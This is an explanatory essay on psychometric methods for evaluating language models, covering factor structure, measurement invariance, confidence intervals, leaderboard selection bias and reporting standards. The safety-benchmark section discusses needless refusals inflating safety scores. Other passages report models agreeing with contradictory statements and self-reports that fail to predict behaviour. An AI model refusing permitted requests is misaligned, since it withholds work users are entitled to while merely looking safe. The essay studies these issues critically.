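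Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to one psychological questionnaire, and had the models predict the same students' answers to six others. The larger models' predictions showed stronger correlations between questionnaires than the students' real answers did. People answer somewhat inconsistently, which could have made the students' correlations too low, but the difference remained after Hsu and colleagues corrected the students' correlations for this.

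Such exaggeration can make a test look more reliable while making it less valid. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that answer surveys in place of people, the average correlation between questionnaire items was 0.36 for the typical language model and 0.22 for people. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability measure based on how well items agree, was therefore higher for the models (0.88 against 0.81). An earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), checked whether the parts of a questionnaire measured distinguishable things. About two thirds of the pairs of parts failed this check for the models, compared with a third for people.

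### Latent factors and the dispute over a general ability

A table of correlations becomes hard to read with dozens of tests. Latent factor models summarise it by assuming that a few unobserved abilities, called factors, produce the scores:

score = loading₁ × ability₁ + loading₂ × ability₂ + … + error

A loading measures how strongly a test responds to an ability. If two tests load only on the same ability, at 0.8 and 0.7, and all the variables are standardised, the tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The software estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. In an exploratory analysis, it may link any test to any factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which links are allowed, so the researcher's theory can be tested against the data.

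Burnell and colleagues (2023) ran the first such analysis of language models, on 29 models and 34 tasks. Ryan Othniel Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Comprehension explained the most shared variance and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's number of parameters.

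Ilić and Gignac (2024) ran a confirmatory analysis on 591 language models, chosen from 3,862 on the Open LLM Leaderboard after removing near-duplicates. They expected to find separate abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get a statistical model with those abilities to fit. A statistical model that did fit had one factor that influenced every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They named this factor "artificial general ability", after the general factor that Spearman proposed for human intelligence in 1904.

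Kearns objects that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a factor analysis that leaves out size will produce a factor on which every test loads. Human test-takers have no comparable design parameter, so psychologists never needed to include one.

The objection explains part of the pattern. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for only 25% of the variance in the general factor. In Kearns's own data, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for size, so much of the correlation remained. Parameter count is also a crude measure of what a developer puts into a model. Better training data or longer training could raise all of a model's scores without changing its size. The general factor could therefore be interpreted as either general ability or general investment in the model, since both interpretations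 predict the same correlations.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's alternative includes size in the statistical model:

ability = w × log(size) + a deviation specific to the model

score = the sum of loadings × abilities + error

Size influences each ability to a different degree, w, and a model can be better or worse than its size predicts. The error term accounts for the peculiarities of individual tests, such as a confusing answer format.

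Ruan and colleagues (2024) propose the main alternative, observational scaling laws. They compress benchmark scores into a few principal components, which are weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variance as possible. They treat these components as abilities and use them to predict performance on other tasks. Principal components have no error term, so a quirk of one benchmark can end up in the estimate of an ability.

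Kearns compared the approaches on 4,395 open models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 multiple-choice subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Scores tend to rise with size in an S-shaped curve, so Kearns straightened the curve by transforming each score s, where c is the score expected from guessing:

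transformed score = log[(s − c)/(1 − s)]

An ordinary factor model of the original scores found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variance. The next table compares the two models on the transformed scores. Fit counts as excellent when the comparative fit index (CFI) is above 0.95 and when the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is below 0.06. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, and a lower value is better.

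| | Factor model without size | Structured model with size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Shared variance explained by the three largest factors | 41%, 37% and 14% | 41%, 36% and 14% |

The factor model reproduces the correlations slightly better, while the structured model has a lower AIC. Kearns prefers the structured model for this reason and concludes that including size shows the general factor to be illusory. But the last row shows that the dominant factor also disappears from the model without size, so transforming the scores was enough to break it up. The lower AIC is expected if a language model's size helps to predict its scores, which nobody in this dispute denies.

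Kearns then tested how well the methods predict high scores. For each subtask in turn, Kearns used the structured model and the observational scaling law to estimate the abilities from the other 18 subtasks. Kearns related those abilities to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask and used the result to predict the top 20%. The final column below gives the averages without "temporal sequences", a subtask that all the methods predicted badly.

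| Method | Average squared error | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model did better than the scaling law on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A more sensitive test, which compares the errors subtask by subtask, gives a p-value of about 0.18. One subtask accounts for 70% of the difference. Both methods did clearly better than size alone, so other benchmark scores carry information about a model beyond its size.

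The data limit what any of these analyses can establish. All the models are open, and the leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks no longer tested what newer models could do. Every subtask is multiple choice, so the analyses can't distinguish an ability from an effect of the shared format. Many models on the leaderboard are modified copies of the same few base models, and Kearns, unlike Ilić and Gignac, did not remove near-duplicates. The 4,395 models therefore provide much less evidence than 4,395 independent models would. Kearns also interpreted the abilities only after seeing which subtasks loaded on them, and recommends a confirmatory analysis next.

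### Several properties under one name

Factor analysis can also show that a single label, such as "safety", covers several properties. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more often, even if it became no more truthful. Reporting a separate score for each factor would show which of them had changed.

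They also found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its score on several of the benchmarks. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%. But a short test built to reproduce a longer one will have the same faults. If the full benchmark rewards needless refusals, so will the ten questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure. This could help designers remove such questions before shortening a benchmark.

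### Tests built for people

Many tests given to language models, including school exams and personality questionnaires, were designed for people. Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance, which means that a model and a person with the same ability must have the same chance of getting any particular score.

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Researchers usually check this in stages. They test whether the same items group together for people and models, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people and models with equal ability get equal scores on each item. Average scores can be compared only if the last test passes. Sühr and colleagues give two reasons to expect these tests to fail. First, designers set the loadings and difficulties using a sample of humans, which doesn't represent language models. Second, the trait itself may not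 carry over to models, because theories of human traits describe behaviour shaped by bodies and social life.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested invariance one question at a time. They gave a 22-question chemistry test to 931 school students and to six chatbots, which each took it 20 times. For each question they fitted

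log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where R is the score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a student and a chatbot with the same score on the rest of the test are equally likely to get the question right. The regression flagged 10 of the 22 questions. The table shows four of them.

| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What it requires |
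|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting an incomplete diagram of particles |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gases |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states |
| All 22 | 71% | 76% | |

The averages are close, but they reflect different strengths. A teacher can reasonably assume that a student who scored 76% can read a simple diagram, but the same assumption about one of these chatbots could easily be wrong.

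To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. One of the ten flagged questions was also flagged in more than 10% of these comparisons, and it had little relation to the rest of the test. They recommend leaving out such questions.

Repeated runs of the same chatbot are less independent than different students, so the chatbot group is closer to six test-takers than to 120, and the p-values overstate the evidence. The method also assumes that the rest of the test is fair. If every question gave chatbots the same advantage, perhaps because the whole test was in their training data, their scores on the other questions would rise too, and the regression would not detect the advantage.

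Personality questionnaires fail more severely. They often include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models often agree with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-taking tests to 56 models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the correlations between average answers to normal and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Habits such as agreeing with everything accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' responses, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. One model may therefore score as more extraverted than another only because it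 agrees with more statements.

Checking reliability alone would not show whether scores track the intended trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable but the five personality factors did not appear. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the factors behind people's answers with those behind three models' answers, and suggested that the traits may not exist in the models.

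Changing the test format sometimes gives more sensible results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that inferred models' values from free text instead of ratings and largely reproduced the pattern psychologists find in people. Another study added detailed scenarios in which the model had to choose what to do, and found sensible relations between traits. Some of the failures may therefore come from the rating scale, as in the example with strong format effects, and be weak evidence about whether models have traits.

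Some specialists in cross-cultural surveys consider full invariance an excessive demand, while others answer that comparisons without it give distorted results. *GYROval* notes that its own measure, an index of emancipative values, lacks invariance even between the populations of different countries. How much invariance an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Saying that a model "has more liberal values than the average Swede" requires invariance between models and people, while ranking models requires it only between models. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that personality questionnaires often lack that too.

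### Predicting results outside the test

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by checking whether a score predicts something people care about directly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether 11 models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour on four tasks. Broad personality questionnaires did not predict it as well as they do in people. Questions about the particular action did, if the model answered them and performed the task in the same conversation. In separate conversations, the answers predicted only behaviour that did not depend much on the immediate prompt. Assigning the model a persona made its self-descriptions more stable but did not make its behaviour match them.

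The result within one conversation could partly be a method effect, since a model that has just stated its intention can read that statement. To predict how a model will treat next month's customers, a company needs the evidence from separate conversations.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used a criterion further from the test. They had 16 language models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts and with value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's students learned in a year than expected for similar students.

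Ratings from models that agreed more with the experts did not align better with student learning, and many were more negatively related to it. Combining models worsened the mismatch with student learning, both when Hardy and Kim kept only unanimous ratings and when they gave more weight to models that scored well on benchmarks of teaching knowledge. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so switching models would not have helped much.

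The models' ratings also resembled the table with strong format effects. Different models' ratings correlated with each other more than with the experts' ratings. A single model's ratings of different aspects of a lesson also correlated with each other more than the experts' did, as if all the models' ratings reflected one general idea of good teaching.

Value-added scores are a noisy criterion. They describe a teacher's whole year, while the models saw only part of one lesson. The models also worked from text, whereas the experts had watched videos. Suppose the ratings of a lesson have a reliability of 0.4 and the value-added scores 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.22. Noise could explain a weak relation, but it would make a positive relation appear negative only by chance in a limited sample.

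*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar gap in tutoring conversations, where models had to identify what was going wrong for a student. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra matched the human consensus with kappas of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52. Two human raters initially agreed with each other at 0.59. The models agreed with one another much more closely than that. If several models make the same mistakes, their agreement is little better evidence than one model's answer.

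A test can also predict well in general and still be of little use for a particular choice. Suppose benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.7 with customer satisfaction across all models, but a company is considering only the best ones, whose scores vary 40% as much. With u for this ratio, and a straight-line relation with even scatter, the correlation among the candidates is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.28/0.77 = 0.37

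The benchmark now explains about 13% of the differences in satisfaction, down from 49%, although it has not become less valid. The company would learn more by testing the candidates on its own customers' requests.

### What correlations leave open

Even a perfect pattern of correlations can fit several explanations of what the tests measure. If there were 100 unrelated small skills, such as carrying a digit or recognising a negation, and each benchmark depended on a random 60 of them, two benchmarks would share 36 skills on average and their scores would correlate at about 0.6 (36/60). This is close to the averages that Burnell et al. and Kearns found, and a factor analysis would produce a general factor even though no general ability existed. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human intelligence tests in 1916.

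Researchers can also rotate the factors in an exploratory factor analysis, replacing them with combinations of the original factors, without changing how well the model fits. One rotation may give a large general factor and a few small ones, while another gives several factors of similar size, and the correlations can't show which version describes real abilities.

Evidence from inside a model can still leave open whether scores track the intended ability if it is only another correlation. Hsu and colleagues found that the larger instruction-tuned models represented psychological traits in an arrangement similar to how those traits correlate in people. The stronger this arrangement was in a model, the more the model's answers tended to exaggerate those correlations (correlation 0.68). With only 14 model versions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.89. The models' general level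 of training could also affect both the arrangement and the exaggeration, although the relation held after adjusting for size.

A researcher can learn more by changing an ability and seeing which scores change with it. In the example with maths and history, the researcher could train one copy of a model on free-response mathematics and another on multiple-choice history. If the first copy improves on multiple-choice maths but not on history, the two maths tests share something specific to mathematics. If the second copy also improves on multiple-choice maths, part of that score reflects skill with the format. To find out whether the maths tests share reasoning or memorised methods, the researcher would have to train more copies, some on reasoning and some on memorised methods, and test them all on problems that those methods can't solve.

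## Judging a published score or ranking

Most people who use an evaluation score did not produce it. They read that a new model scored 67% on a benchmark and came fifth on its leaderboard, and they can't rerun the test or see the individual answers. They can still judge the number by asking five questions in order:

1. Which sources of error does the interval cover?
2. Is the gap between the models larger than the uncertainty in it?
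3. How many versions did the developer test before publishing this one?
4. Who chose the prompt, the tools and the judge?
5. What claim does the publisher draw from the score?

### What the interval covers

Published scores often lack a confidence interval. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a single run per task as standard practice for agents in papers, model releases and leaderboards. A reader who knows the score and the number of items can still calculate a 95% confidence interval. For a score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it is about ±3.5 points, but the real uncertainty is larger because the tasks come from only 12 repositories.

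Published intervals can also leave out most of the error. Messing looked at how several well-known benchmarks calculate theirs.

| What the interval covers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No interval | SWE-bench, τ-bench |
| Only reruns of the same items | Terminal-Bench 2.0, MLE-bench, PaperBench, Vals.ai |
| The choice of items or votes | AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena |

A confidence interval based only on reruns leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5 system card that resampling a model's attempts at each problem "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

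Messing calculated the difference this makes for Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduces this set of 89 tasks, which an agent carries out on the command line. Leaderboard runs usually include five attempts at each task, and the published interval reflects only the variation between those attempts.

The reanalysis used 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds, which the leaderboard calls harnesses. Messing ranked the models by their scores with one scaffold, Terminus 2. The published intervals overlap for 12 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in this ranking. Messing's wider intervals, which treat the 89 tasks as a sample and allow for a model doing unusually well with one scaffold, overlap for all 16 pairs.

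The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A gap between two models includes two such effects, so this interaction alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. If a lead measured with one scaffold is supposed to hold for other scaffolds, its 95% interval would be about ±10 points even with unlimited tasks. A company that plans to use Terminus 2 can leave this component out of the interval.

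### Whether the gap is larger than the uncertainty

When intervals cover the right sources of error, two scores can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. Checking for overlap, as readers often do, is therefore too strict a test. Suppose two models score 70% ± 3 and 65% ± 3. The intervals overlap between 67% and 68%, but if the errors are independent, the interval for the gap is ±√(3² + 3²), or ±4.2 points, so the 5-point lead is statistically significant. With a paired comparison on the same items, an even smaller lead can be significant.

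An analysis posted on LessWrong, *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, tested the score gaps between 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, each a combination of a model and a scaffold. It resampled whole tasks, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found no significant difference for 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours. The agents in places 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. But 77% of all 325 pairs differed significantly, so the leaderboard can separate strong agents from weak ones even though it can't put neighbours in order. The post calls the other 23% "statistically equivalent", but failing to find a difference on 89 tasks does not show that two agents are equally good.

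On leaderboards that rank models by votes, a handful of votes can decide first place. Chatbot Arena gives each model a strength θ and uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the change. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing 2 made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, someone had preferred a model ranked below 40th to one of the GPT-4 versions.

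On MT-Bench, where experts compared answers to 80 questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions made this ranking more robust. It also covered only six models, and the leaders may have been further apart. The method looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so its results don't describe what would happen if two random votes were removed. They do show that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so a reader should treat them as joint first.

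### How many versions the developer tried

If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high. Suppose K versions are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected gain from publishing the highest is

expected gain = E[max(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_K)] × σ

where each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The table assumes that σ is 2 points.

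| Versions tested (K) | Expected maximum of K draws | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

The gain from publishing the best score grows slowly after the first few versions, so reducing the noise can help more than limiting the number of versions tested. If the versions really differ, choosing the best score also tends to pick a better model. With 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise with the same standard deviation, the published score would be about 5.7 points above the average version's score, and half of that difference would be real.

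Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Developers could keep the scores of unreleased versions private. To see how much chance alone could change a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of roughly ±20, so a difference of 17 is unsurprising. A developer who published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models by luck.

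Messing estimated the expected gain from 27 versions on the Arena's Elo scale. On that scale, a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, excluding ties. Messing made the estimates by resampling 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model, then projected them to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard.

| Who compares the answers | Gain on the 4,676 matches | Projected gain on the live leaderboard |
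|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
| Three judges with five prompts, averaged | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

The live leaderboard uses human votes, so the relevant estimate is 10 Elo. A leaderboard that used a single judge instead of human voters would remain easy to exploit, no matter how many matches it collected.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the gain is about 11 Elo after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. Messing's projection, adjusted to the same number of tests and votes, would be about 12. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily.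 It also says that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping intervals, that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, and that any developer can test multiple versions.

Overlapping intervals are consistent with the concern about selection, because selecting the highest score favors versions that benefited from this noise. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address cherry-picking. In its longer reply, Arena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If the final score combines 2,000 votes from before release with 2,000 new ones, about half of the selection bias will remain, whereas a score based only on the new votes would have none.

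New votes do not remove the effects of training for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they increased the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language-model judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

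### Who chose the prompt, tools and judge

A developer that tests only one version of a model may still have tried many ways of running it. In the LessWrong analysis, Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 15 points across four scaffolds, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 22 points across two, and Gemini 3 Pro's by only 4 points across four. A lead of a few points could easily come from the choice of scaffold.

Hardware can affect the score too. Anthropic gave agents different amounts of memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points, and the effect was larger on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-bench gain is small compared with the effect of some scaffolds, but a company might publicize a lead of that size.

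These choices can also reverse the conclusions of research that uses language models to label texts. For example, a political scientist might have a model label party manifestos to test whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

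| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions with the most capable models | About 31% of hypotheses |
| Wrong conclusions with small models | About 50% of hypotheses |
| At least one setup produced a false effect | 94.4% of cases with no true effect |
| At least one setup hid a true effect | 98.1% of true effects |
| At least one setup reversed a true effect | 68.3% of true effects |

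The first two rows estimate how often an honest researcher would go wrong with a reasonable setup. The last three show what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying every model and prompt and reporting only one. None of these percentages is the share of published findings that are wrong. The human labels may also contain mistakes. Many of the errors occurred near the threshold of statistical significance, where small changes matter most, and error rates approached 70% for p-values close to 0.05.

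Careful prompting offers little protection against error, since prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variance in error risk that the researchers could explain. The false positive rate was around 10% when researchers used a hundred human labels alone, and 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections also reduced false positives, but in some cases they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. It therefore helps to look for evidence that researchers fixed their setup in advance, or for results from every setup they tried.

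### What a ranking can support

Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings can be informative even when the scores behind them are not. Models' accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, does not carry over to other image collections, but their order largely does. The order also stayed the same when researchers trained the main ImageNet models from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy dataset they had built that resembles ImageNet only in size.

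Hardt does not extend this conclusion to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that developers prepare their models for different tasks. Another is that adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by how many comparisons they win across two tasks. Model A beats B on the first task and B beats A on the second, so they tie. Then the leaderboard adds a weak model C, which ranks between A and B on the first task and last on the second. A now wins three of its four comparisons and B only two, although neither model has changed.

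Rankings of language models agree more across benchmarks when the models are equally prepared for each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, both as released and after training every model on the same practice data for each benchmark. The training raised the average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, the chance that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order rose from 76% to 88% on average. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar improvements without a separate set of training data, including between two mathematics benchmarks.

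These results support using a ranking to choose a model that a company will train further for its own task. They are weaker evidence about which model works best as released, because further training changes the order of the models. The models in the 2025 study had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

A ranking cannot support a claim about an absolute level, such as a promise to keep unsafe replies below 3%. A hospital can't tell from a model's first-place rank whether the model is safe enough to use.

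### What a report should contain

Readers can rarely answer all five questions from what publishers release. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 101,900 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That last figure covers a small and possibly unusual group, but it suggests that a single published score is a poor guide to what another tester would find.

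Official guidance now calls for much of the missing information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document tells evaluators to define the construct before testing and to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. If they adjust the test along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record would help a reader work out how many setups the evaluator tried. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft with similar aims, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

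For scores that depend on a judge, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions on five cards. The questions cover which models, prompts and settings the evaluator tried, whether the criteria changed after those trials, and why the evaluator stopped. They also cover the judge's version and the date of use, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

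The next table shows what a short report could contain, using the earlier example of a chatbot's toxic replies. The details are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The share of replies to customers in May that most adult users would find toxic |
| System | Chatbot version 3.2, with its usual instructions and filters |
| Items | 10,200 randomly chosen replies, in English only |
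| Judge | Exact version, date and prompt; 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 200 replies that people also rated |
| Result | 5.9% after correction, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 9.6% |
| What the interval covers | The choice of replies and uncertainty in the judge's error rates, but not shared mistakes by the human raters |
| What the evaluator tried | Two chatbot versions and three judge prompts, with all six results |
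| Limits | No evidence about users who deliberately provoke the chatbot |

A report of a benchmark score should also name the benchmark's version. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, for example, removed 8 tasks and fixed 19 for version 4.0.

Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so their own system collects most of its information automatically from existing sources. It can show which settings are missing, but it can't recover what a developer never published, such as the scores of 26 other versions.
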